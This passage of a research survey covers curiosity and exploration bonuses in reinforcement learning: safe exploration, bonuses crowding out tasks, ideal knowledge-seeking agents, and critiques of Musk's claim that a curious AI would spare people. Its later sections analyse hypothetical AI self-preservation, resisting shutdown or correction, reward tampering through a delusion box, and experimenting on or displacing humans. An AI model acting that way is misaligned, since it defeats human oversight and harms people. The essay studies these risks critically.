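More recent methods need less information in advance. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has several objectives and explores before anyone has decided how to weigh them. The agent does not know the cost function but observes a noisy cost after each action. If the designers supply a policy whose expected costs are strictly below every cap, and also tell the agent what those costs are, every policy the agent runs is safe with high probability. If they supply only the policy, the agent can estimate its costs cautiously and keep the same guarantee. If they supply neither, the agent has to find a safe policy itself, and it may exceed the caps by a total amount that does not grow with the length of exploration but can still include irreversible harm.

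"Violation" can also mean different things during learning and for the finished policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies agents that know their reward and constraint functions. It proves that the finished policy can have zero violation, but this takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes as allowing a small violation. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the cap. With ten steps and a margin of 1, the factor is 100. To measure violation during learning, the paper adds up how far each episode is above or below the cap and counts the total only if it is positive. A careful episode can therefore offset one in which the agent breaks a vase, even though the vase stays broken.

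Other proofs rely on different assumptions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires safety in every learning episode, and assumes known limits on how sharply the world's behaviour and its costs can change between similar situations. A shared room has no periodic resets, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that two earlier methods of safe learning need them, along with a safe policy and observed costs.

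Experiments suggest that a cost limit can work for curious agents. *ActSafe* (2024) compared an agent that explored by intrinsic reward under a cost limit with OPAX, an explorer without one. Both covered the simulated state space well, but OPAX broke the safety limits, while the constrained agent incurred no costs during learning. A third agent had the same limit but relied on its average prediction without allowing for error, and it was also unsafe. This result supports using cautious estimates, as SWEET does. However, the researchers had already specified what counted as a cost.

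Even then, learning agents often violate their constraints. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces many violations during training to agents that underestimate future costs. Its proposed agent remembers risky regions and uses a pseudo-count of its visits there to add an intrinsic cost, the reverse of a novelty bonus. This greatly reduced violations in the paper's experiments, with little loss of task performance.

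### Harms that nobody priced

All these methods assume that the cost signal already reflects what people care about. Suppose the designers penalize broken vases but forget the private letters in the desk drawers. Under SWEET, any policy that leaves the vase alone and opens the drawers is within the cap, and a robot that is uncertain about the drawers' contents has a reason to choose such a policy. The constraint may even increase the intrusion by steering the robot away from the vase and towards whatever the cost signal omits. Impact penalties are meant to avoid the need for a complete list of harms.

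SWEET lets the designers change the cost function between exploration and planning. If the owner complains, the designers can add the letters to the new constraint so that the finished robot leaves them alone, but the robot will already have read them while exploring.

Designers could instead try to learn the costs from people. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, start from the observation that safety requirements are often subjective and hard to write down. In their method, people compare pairs of the robot's trips and label each trip safe or unsafe. A common statistical tool, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such comparisons into numbers. It predicts that people will prefer trip 1 to trip 2 with probability

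1/(1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the learned costs of the two trips. Training then adjusts the learned costs so that safe trips fall below zero and unsafe ones above it.

A model can rank every trip correctly and still underestimate the danger. Suppose nine trips have a cost of 0 and one, in which the robot brings down a shelf, has a cost of 100. The average cost is 10, which exceeds a cap of 5. A model that assigns −1 to each harmless trip and +1 to the disaster ranks them correctly, but its average is −0.8, and the robot appears safe because that is below zero. Li, Ruan and Geng argue that real costs are often skewed this way because one accident tends to lead to others, so they train the model to score unsafe trips above a positive margin. If this raises the learned cost of the disaster to 10, the average becomes 0.1 and the robot is correctly classed as unsafe. On simulated safety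 benchmarks, their method matched the true requirements more closely than earlier methods and improved both safety and reward.

The method still depends on who labels the trips and what they can see. An annotator who watches the robot cross the room may label the trip safe without knowing that the letters were private, and the letters' owner may never get to label anything. The model also needs examples of unsafe trips to learn from, and outside a simulator those trips may do real harm.

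Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask for help while it acts. When a situation is unlike any it has met before, a human mentor shows it what to do. The agent needs no safe policy in advance and no resets. Plaut and colleagues prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. Progress can be very slow, though. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

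A mentor can prevent harms that no designer thought to penalize, since the robot could ask before it opens its first drawer. But whether it asks depends on how it measures similarity, and the proof assumes that what the robot learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. If the measure treats a drawer of private letters as similar to a drawer of spanners, the robot may open the letter drawer without asking.

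## When the exploration bonus displaces the task

Most curious agents learn from the task reward and the exploration bonus at the same time, so the bonus can draw them away from the task. This cannot happen while an agent is exploring before it has a task. Researchers have measured the problem on dozens of games and proposed several fixes, some with proofs.

### When the best policy changes

Let J_task(π) be the discounted task reward that an agent can expect under a policy π, and let J_int(π) be the discounted intrinsic reward. With a bonus of weight β, the agent maximises

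J_task(π) + β · J_int(π)

The bonus crowds out the task when the policy that maximises this sum earns less task reward than some other policy would.

Suppose a distraction yields a bonus of 0.25 per step forever, as the random pixel did. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value is 25β. If the task gives a reward of 10 once and ends the episode, the agent abandons the task when β exceeds 0.4. The best policy switches abruptly from finishing the task immediately at β = 0.39 to never finishing it at β = 0.41.

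The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the distraction is worth 2.5β, so β would have to exceed 4 for the bonus to displace the task. With γ = 0.999, it is worth 250β, and β only has to exceed 0.04. An agent that gives more weight to distant rewards is therefore easier to distract with a reward that never runs out.

The agent's choice also depends on the fact that finishing the task ends the episode. If the agent could return to the distraction afterward, it would lose only one step of watching, worth 0.25β, and would do the task first unless β exceeded 40.

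A bonus that shrinks with repetition can delay the task without replacing it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) analyses such delays in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal for a reward of 1. The agent also receives β/n on its nth visit to a square within an episode. Suppose β = 0.02, the discount factor γ is 0.995, and the agent has just reached the square next to the goal for the first time. Waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the goal reward by 0.005 but adds a bonus of 0.01, because it counts as a second visit. Waiting again adds about 0.007. A third wait adds only enough to offset the loss from delay, so the best policy waits two steps before finishing. The counts reset each episode, so further training does not remove the delay.

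### When only the learning suffers

An agent can also fail at a task even when the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because it has to learn that policy from experience. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that the bonus changes during learning. It starts high and falls as the agent learns, but the agent's estimate of an action's value still includes the earlier, higher bonuses.

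Suppose looking behind a curtain gives a reward of 1 on each of the first ten visits and nothing afterwards, while working on the task gives 0.1 each time. The agent's estimate of the curtain's reward starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. After ten visits, the estimate is 0.65. The agent then makes eighteen more unrewarded visits before the estimate drops below 0.1 and it returns to the task.

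Morere and Ramos instead keep two estimates for each action, one of future task reward (Q) and one of future exploration reward (U). The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q + κU

where κ plays the role of β. Designers can set κ to zero at any time and get the agent's current task policy without retraining it. Morere and Ramos report that an agent built this way outperformed agents with ordinary bonuses on a set of simulated control problems. The separation makes the bonus easy to switch off, but a large κ that stays on can still crowd out the task.

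*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows experimentally that rewards too small to change the best policy can still ruin learning. In the game MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path to a goal worth 1. Each step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to remember which squares were safe. Without a bonus, success rates ranged from 14% to 20% of episodes across agents with five different kinds of memory.

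The researchers then added about 0.0008 to the task reward each time the agent returned to a familiar square. Collecting these bonuses forever would be worth at most 0.16, so heading for the goal remained the best policy. Yet success fell to between 2% and 7%. In another version, they instead subtracted about 0.008 for each step off the path. A perfect player would never incur this penalty, but every agent's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on familiar safe squares until time ran out.

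In both versions the task reward caused the problem, and a novelty bonus fixed it. With either of two bonuses, an agent with a type of memory called RetNet recovered to between 53% and 57%, about what it achieved with a bonus in the original game. One of the bonuses was only about a third as large as the penalty for leaving the path, so it did not work simply by outweighing the penalty. These results are a warning to designers who want to penalize agents for disturbing things, because a penalty that a perfect agent would never incur can stop a learning agent from trying anything.

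### Bonuses across sixty Atari games

Many exploration methods became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the benefits extended to other games. They added four bonuses separately to the same learning program, Rainbow: RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and two kinds of pseudo-count. They compared the results with those of an agent that usually takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally takes a random one.

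On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the agent without a bonus. On six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and the agent without one clearly scored highest on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in some and hurt about as much in others.

The averages hide large changes in individual games. After 50 million frames, one of the pseudo-count agents scored 19,228 in Seaquest, compared with 4,916 for the agent without a bonus. But the same pseudo-count cut the Robotank score from 62.2 to 4.6 and roughly halved the Battle Zone score. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, states that bonuses "typically hurt performance" on easier games.

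One possible explanation was that Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration. They therefore retuned RND and one pseudo-count on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside the set. Training five times as long did not help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because it replays rare but important experiences more often than ordinary ones.

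We cannot tell from scores alone whether a bonus changed the best policy or only interfered with learning. A count bonus should fade over a long run, which suggests interference, but the bonus may still be large when training stops.

### Letting the agent adjust the weight

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method that reduces the exploration bonus when it lowers task reward. EIPO starts from the problem of maximising the sum of task reward and bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as any policy can. If an agent could solve this exactly, the bonus would affect only its choice between equally good ways of doing the task.

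Nobody knows the highest achievable task reward in advance, so EIPO uses an approximation:

1. The agent trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on a combined reward, (1 + α) · r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic.
2. It estimates which of the two earns more task reward.
3. If the combined policy earns less, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls.
4. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and the process repeats.

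In the earlier example with β = 1, the distraction is worth 25 and the task 10. The agent returns to the task once α exceeds 1.5, because the task then counts for more than 25. A weakness of the approximation is that the comparison gives no reason to change α if both policies are equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small maze with a reward at the top and dots that appeared in random places along a bottom corridor. The dots kept producing novelty, and an agent with an RND bonus did worse than one with no bonus. The EIPO agent did best. Its α fell while the agent searched for the reward and rose after the agent found it.

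They then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Averaged over the games, a run with an RND bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run trained on the task reward alone, while an EIPO run had a 65% chance. The average scores below show the range of results.

| Game | Task reward only | With RND bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
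| Battle Zone | 83,826 | 47,128 | 87,478 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 137,036 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |

How easy exploration is in a game seems to be a poor guide to whether a bonus will lower an agent's score. Chen and colleagues describe the bonus as a distraction in games where exploration is easy, but their scores only partly support this. Of the 34 games they list that are also classed as easy in the classification used by Taïga and colleagues, the bonus lowered the average score in 14, raised it in 19 and made no difference in one. It also lowered the score in 8 of 15 games classed as hard. Many of the differences were small.

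EIPO recovered most of the score lost to the bonus. In 12 of the 14 easy games where the bonus lowered the score, EIPO scored higher than the agent trained on the task alone. The exceptions were Asterix and Crazy Climber. In Gopher, EIPO lost a large gain that the ordinary bonus had produced.

Tuning β by hand for each game did not match these results. Chen and colleagues tried several weights in six games, and no single setting worked consistently. In James Bond, a heavy bonus beat a very light one. For a fixed intrinsic reward, raising β can never increase the task reward of the policy that maximizes the combined reward, because it only gives the agent more reason to trade task reward for intrinsic reward. The heavier bonus must therefore have helped the agent learn. A bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule did better than a constant one but worse than EIPO, partly because the agent needed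 more exploration late in training in some games, such as Carnival.

EIPO was less reliable with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so the module's bonus rewards the agent for dying. EIPO reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In the driving game Enduro, EIPO could not completely turn off the bonus's effect, and the agent performed poorly.

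### A bonus that cancels out

A different approach is to pay the bonus in a form that adds up to nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that designers can add a reward of the following form without changing which policies are best:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Designers call this potential-based shaping.

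Suppose Φ is 5 in front of a television and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. A robot that walks up to the television receives 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Each further step there gives 4.95 − 5 = −0.05. If the robot stays forever, these losses add up to −4.95 after discounting, which cancels the initial 4.95. If it leaves, it loses 5 in one step, and the discounted total is again zero.

The same cancellation happens on any route, because each state's potential enters once as a gain and once as a loss. Over N steps, only the ends remain:

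total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent cannot change its first state, but if the episode ends, it may be able to choose its final state, so designers set the potential there to zero. Every policy then receives the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Most intrinsic rewards do not fit this formula, because they depend on what the agent has seen before as well as on its current state. Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. Their method pays the intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode and then deducts all of it, with interest:

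final deduction = Σ rₙ / γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ

where rₙ is the intrinsic reward at step n and the sum runs over every step before the last. In an episode of 100 steps with a bonus of 0.25 on each of the first 99, the agent collects 24.75 and then loses about 42.6. The deduction is larger because it arrives later and γ discounts it more. Seen from the start of the episode, both amounts are worth 15.8.

The interest also stops the agent from gaining by delaying the end. At any moment, the bonuses still to come cancel with the matching part of the deduction, leaving only the deduction for bonuses already collected. The agent's next actions can't change the present value of that remaining deduction, so only the task reward should affect its choice.

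### What the cancellation costs

The proof guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it quickly, or at all. Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so the deduction puts a large penalty on the last step of every episode. An agent may then learn to avoid the places where episodes end, which in many tasks include the goal. Forbes and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected deduction is about zero.

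In DoorKey with β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the corrected method learned a reliable policy after about 1.3 million steps and then averaged 51 moves per episode. An agent with an ordinary bonus needed 6.1 million steps and averaged 62 moves, which fits the prediction that such an agent will delay reaching the goal. Neither the uncorrected method nor an agent without a bonus learned to reach the goal reliably.

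With a weaker bonus and a lower discount factor, the ordinary bonus was the fastest, taking 1.5 million steps compared with 1.7 million for the corrected method. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it solves the task. The corrected method relies on the agent taking time to learn this, because an agent that understood the deduction from the start would have no reason to follow the bonus.

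Another experiment used a small grid with a cliff and an RND bonus that was deliberately weighted too heavily. The agent with the ordinary bonus never reached the goal, while the agent with the corrected method did as well as one without a bonus. On a much longer cliff, none of the agents learned a stable route in the time allowed.

The guarantee also does not cover empowerment, which depends on actions the agent could take in the future. It applies only to episodes that end, since a robot that runs indefinitely would never reach the deduction.

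### When a bonus is unnecessary

Sometimes the task reward is informative enough that an exploration bonus adds nothing. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove this for tasks that meet two conditions. They state the conditions using reward machines, which are small automata that track the past events on which the reward depends.

Under the first condition, any such machine that reproduces the expected reward must also track everything in the past that helps predict what comes next. The agent then learns from the reward to remember what it needs. Under the second condition, no potential-based correction can improve on an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

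If both conditions hold, this short-sighted agent is already optimal. The proof uses the shaping formula. Under the first condition, the designers could in principle set the potential equal to the best achievable future reward, and the corrected agent would then always pick the best action. Under the second, the correction brings no improvement, so the agent must have been choosing optimally without it.

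A memory game illustrates the result. The agent watches ten symbols and then has to repeat them in reverse order. Its actions don't affect what it sees while it watches, so there is nothing to explore. Neither bonus changed any agent's success rate by more than eight percentage points, whether the agent received a reward for each correct symbol or the whole reward at the end. The theorem covers at most one of these two versions, because they differ on the second condition, so the lack of anything to explore probably explains the small change in the other.

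An unnecessary bonus can still do harm. The theorem describes the best policy when the agent has only the task reward. If the designers add a large enough bonus, the agent may prefer a distraction, as in the example with the threshold of 0.4. The theorem also does not describe how an agent learns.

Experiments in MysteryPath provide some evidence of the harm. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded a RetNet agent for each step forward along the hidden path, it succeeded in 75% of episodes without an exploration bonus. Adding a bonus for novelty at every step reduced its success rate to 61%. With a bonus only for the first visit to a place, the rate was 78%, too close to 75% to count as an improvement. When the agent received no reward for progress, each bonus more than tripled its success rate. Designers therefore need to know what an agent already learns from the task reward before they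 decide whether to add a bonus.

### What the task reward leaves out

These repairs all assume that the task reward fully describes what the designers want. When it doesn't, the repairs preserve its faults. The robot rewarded only for delivering a box prefers the straight path through the vase to the longer detour. A bonus that cancels out leaves that preference unchanged. EIPO's constraint, if the robot could satisfy it exactly, would rule out the detour because it earns less task reward.

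The task reward also cannot guide choices that do not affect it. Suppose two corridors are equally long, and one passes a resident who wakes easily. Potential-based shaping leaves both routes equally good. Under EIPO's exact constraint, the robot would take whichever route offered more intrinsic reward, and a resident who reacts to the robot may well be more novel than an empty corridor. If the robot has until evening to deliver the box, and waiting until then doesn't reduce the task reward, it can read the letters in the desk drawers first.

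The repairs help only when the designers have included people in the task reward, since otherwise the robot has no penalty for disturbing them. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for waking the resident but gains 3 for the novelty of the encounter. An ordinary bonus makes waking the resident worthwhile, but if the bonus cancels out, the robot is left with a net loss. Even then, the guarantee applies to the best policy, not to what the robot does while learning, so it offers less protection during training than a cap on penalties.

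## Whether an agent that values only knowledge would spare people

An agent that values only knowledge has no other task for curiosity to distract it from, so the main worry is that it would neglect people. It might ignore them, keep them as objects of study, or harm them to find something out. Elon Musk has argued that a sufficiently curious AI would protect people, and has proposed this as a way to make AI safe. Theorists had already studied idealized agents of this kind, which have unlimited computing power.

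### Two ideal knowledge seekers

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) removed the reward from AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent described in the section on empowerment. The resulting agent's only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

The agent gives each computable world it might be in a prior weight. By averaging the worlds' predictions with these weights, it obtains a probability ξ for any sequence of observations. Orseau's entropy-seeking agent, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it, chooses actions that maximise

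E[−log ξ(observations | actions)]

up to some time limit. It therefore seeks observations that it considers improbable. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an information-seeking agent, which instead maximises its expected information gain about which world it is in.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps and must choose between two rooms. One contains a machine that tosses a fair coin at every step, and the other contains ten sealed letters, each with one of sixteen equally likely messages. The coin offers 100 bits of entropy but no information about how the world works, while the letters offer 40 bits of both. An agent that seeks entropy would watch the coin, and one that seeks information would open the letters. If nothing happened by chance, the two agents would have the same objective.

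*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that, in computable worlds without chance, both the entropy seeker and the information seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that their choices eventually become as good as any available in their current situation. In worlds with chance, noise distracts the entropy seeker. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information seeker does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

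These guarantees are about learning, and the agent that is better at seeking knowledge is also the one that reads other people's letters. A trap here is a situation in which the agent could learn nothing more, so trapping a person does not count as one.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do if they could tamper with their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box, and it then observes

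d(what the world sent)

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and that if the box does exist, ignoring it would earn an average reward of r̄. Using the box is then worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5. Similarly, an agent with a goal will use the box to show itself that the goal has been reached, and an agent that values correct predictions will use it to show itself something predictable.

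A knowledge seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the box's program and already knows what the box will show. The output cannot help it decide between theories about the world outside. In Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment".

Ring and Orseau support this with a "statement" backed by "arguments", which is weaker than a theorem. The statement is that an optimal knowledge seeker will not use the box *consistently*. Orseau also acknowledged in the interview that the entropy-seeking agent might stare at a detuned television forever, which one could regard as self-delusion.

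Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it does what its designers specified. But this reliability is a drawback for bystanders. An agent that feeds itself fake rewards needs little from the world except its own survival, though it might eliminate threats to secure that. A knowledge seeker stays "interested in every part of its environment", including people. It also has to survive and cannot keep learning if someone rewrites its code, so anyone who wants to switch it off or correct it is an obstacle.

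### Trying everything

Many agents seek knowledge to earn more reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such agents will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if they explore enough to guarantee success in every computable world.

The theorem applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all such worlds, including those that involve chance or irreversible mistakes. It also assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent can never secure nearly maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to follow some fixed plan that would cause the event with at least some minimum probability ε.

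The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only three times, although it keeps getting the chance to try again. We can describe a computable world that is identical to the real one until the fourth try, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent has no evidence against being in that world, and if it were, it would be missing out forever. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, it must therefore make the fourth try, and by the same argument every later one.
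2. If the plan causes the event with probability at least ε each time, the chance that the event has not happened after n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The assumption about heaven matters in the first step because an agent that already had nearly maximal reward could gain almost nothing more from the imaginary world.

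The title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. If the agent instead becomes unable to destroy itself, Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated, on the grounds that an advanced agent must have lost a great deal of freedom for that to happen. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height. He never tested the idea, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing such ideas.

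Cohen and colleagues concentrate on harm to the agent, but the theorem covers any event that would appear in the agent's record of its observations, such as the agent killing someone. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to kill, it eventually will, without any hostility, because it cannot rule out that the same actions would lead to a great reward. Alternatively, it could lose the ability to kill, perhaps because people have locked it up.

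The theorem does not establish how long this would take, and practical agents are not asymptotically optimal in every computable world. The theorem also does not apply directly to an agent that seeks only knowledge, because it defines optimality in terms of reward. But two of the agents it covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts during which they maximise expected information gain, as the information-seeking agent does.

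### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who may be a person. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. The rest of the time, it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. Mentee hands over control based on expected information gain, unlike the agent in the section on exploring before any task is given, which asked for help in unfamiliar situations.

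There is a proof that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty about the world and its mentor. If it kept handing over control at a substantial rate, it would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible.

Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 cells containing walls, traps and dispensers that usually gave a reward of 1. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

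Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor's behavior. A mentor who avoids traps but doesn't mind waking residents would teach the agent to do the same. Cohen and colleagues add that Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety, because it might generalize badly and cause a disaster while pursuing reward.

### Musk's argument

When Musk launched the company xAI in July 2023, he said that it would build an AGI with "the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe", as Fortune (2023) reported. He presented this as an alternative to programming morality into an AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. He gave a longer version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument runs roughly as follows:

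1. Developers can build an AI whose purpose is to understand the universe.
2. To understand the universe, the AI has to exist and be curious about everything in it, including where humanity is going.
3. People are more interesting than what would be there without them. Mars is mostly rocks, and Earth is much more interesting.
4. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would lose all the information that humanity could still provide.
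5. The AI will therefore preserve people and want to see them prosper.

Musk told Patel these were probabilities, not certainties. He also said he did not expect people to remain in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so the AI's values would have to protect them.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, still uses the slogan. Its page *Understand the Universe* describes a mission to build AI tools that help researchers solve complex problems, and does not mention curiosity as a way of keeping people safe. The safety argument is Musk's own, and he does not rely on it entirely. He told Patel that he would also instruct Grok, the company's AI, not to forget to expand human consciousness, which would be unnecessary if curiosity alone were enough to keep people safe.

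### Can developers build a curious AI?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Musk's 2023 statement in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One of his objections is that nobody knows how to give an AI a precise goal. If developers reward an AI for acting curious, it may learn any of several goals that produce the same behaviour in training, such as knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. An AI with that goal would explore jungles and send out probes at first, but once it was powerful enough, it could achieve the goal more easily by emptying the solar system.

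The theory of knowledge seeking helps a little with Alexander's example, because an AI that empties the solar system values certainty rather than learning. Orseau similarly said in the Muehlhauser interview that an agent that wanted to predict every possible future might jump into a trap where all its observations were the same, but a knowledge seeker would see no value in that. A reward for information gain would therefore rule out the behavior in Alexander's example, if developers could install exactly that reward in an advanced AI.

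In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to seek truth does not make it care about truth. They cite an episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that this difficulty affects every plan that depends on an AI's goals. Alexander thinks curiosity makes it worse because an AI that is only curious is harder to correct. Someone who has built an AI that follows orders can order it to be curious, and can order it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but an AI that is only curious has no reason to obey. Musk's second premise makes the problem worse, since an AI that must exist to understand the universe has a reason to resist being switched off.

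### Interesting compared with what?

An AI that maximises its knowledge would compare people with the best alternative use of the resources they use, not with rocks, as Musk does. When Patel asked why the AI would not find something else on Earth more interesting, Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would teach it little. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Alexander asks whether an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

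A machine also needs a formal definition of "interesting" before it can pursue it, and something dull may score highest under that definition. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for AI and expected it to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in reply that an AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt trivial data and later reveal the key, as he recounts in *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the website Arbital.

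Suppose such a device encrypts a million zeros with a secret 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the record with the key, a short decryption program and a note that the original was all zeros. This saves nearly a million bits, but the AI has learned almost nothing. The AI can then repeat the process with a new key, and no stage requires people.

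The example depends on how the designers measure progress. An AI that had learned to search its records for keys might compress the next stream without improving its compressor, and Schmidhuber's rule would then give it no reward, though the devices could avoid this by using a new kind of cipher each time. The example also assumes limited computing power, since an unlimited agent could try all the keys and find the zeros before the device revealed anything. If the device picks its keys at random, an ideal information seeker would soon treat them as noise. But any real AI will have limited computing power, and Yudkowsky's example shows that a plausible definition of interest can reward it for something that no scientist would care about.

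### Would it leave people free?

Even if people were the most interesting things in the universe, an AI might not treat them well. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find suffering as informative as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer and keep the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation. Or it might learn what it wanted to know about happy people and move on, as researchers have done with colonies of contented rats.

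Yudkowsky and Soares write that happy, healthy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for an AI whose goal is to produce truths.

The doorbell example from the section on learning shows why leaving people free is an inefficient way to learn about them. Suppose an AI wants to observe fifty cases of a resident waking suddenly at night. If something wakes the resident on one night in a hundred, the AI has to watch for about 5,000 nights, or nearly fourteen years. If it rings the bell itself, it needs fifty nights. It also learns more about causes, because it chose when to ring. An experimenter who cares about the resident would accept the delay, but an AI that values only knowledge would ring the bell.

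Patel also objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics, so the ability to find truths about nature does not ensure that someone will treat people well. Musk replied that many of them were trapped in the system. That may explain their behaviour, but it does not show that a desire for truth would have made them protect anyone.

### Preservation for study

The best defence of Musk's view requires only that people are a source of knowledge that the AI could not replace and could preserve with few resources, not that they are the most interesting things possible. Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet alone. There may also be no quicker way to find out how human societies develop than to let them develop. A scan records people at one moment, and a sufficiently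 detailed simulation might use more resources than the original. An AI that did not know what questions it would ask later would have a further reason not to destroy the only humans it could study.

An agent that values only knowledge should be reluctant to exterminate people while it has more to learn from them. But it would compare what it could learn from people with what it could learn by using Earth's resources in some other way. If people had little left to teach it, it would have reason not to spare them even if sparing them only slightly reduced what it could learn elsewhere.

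The defence also has to explain why preserved people would have good lives. When Patel noted that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees through it, Musk answered that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees. A reserve is better than extinction, but its inhabitants do not set its borders, and they depend on their keepers' continued interest. People protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, not only to study them.

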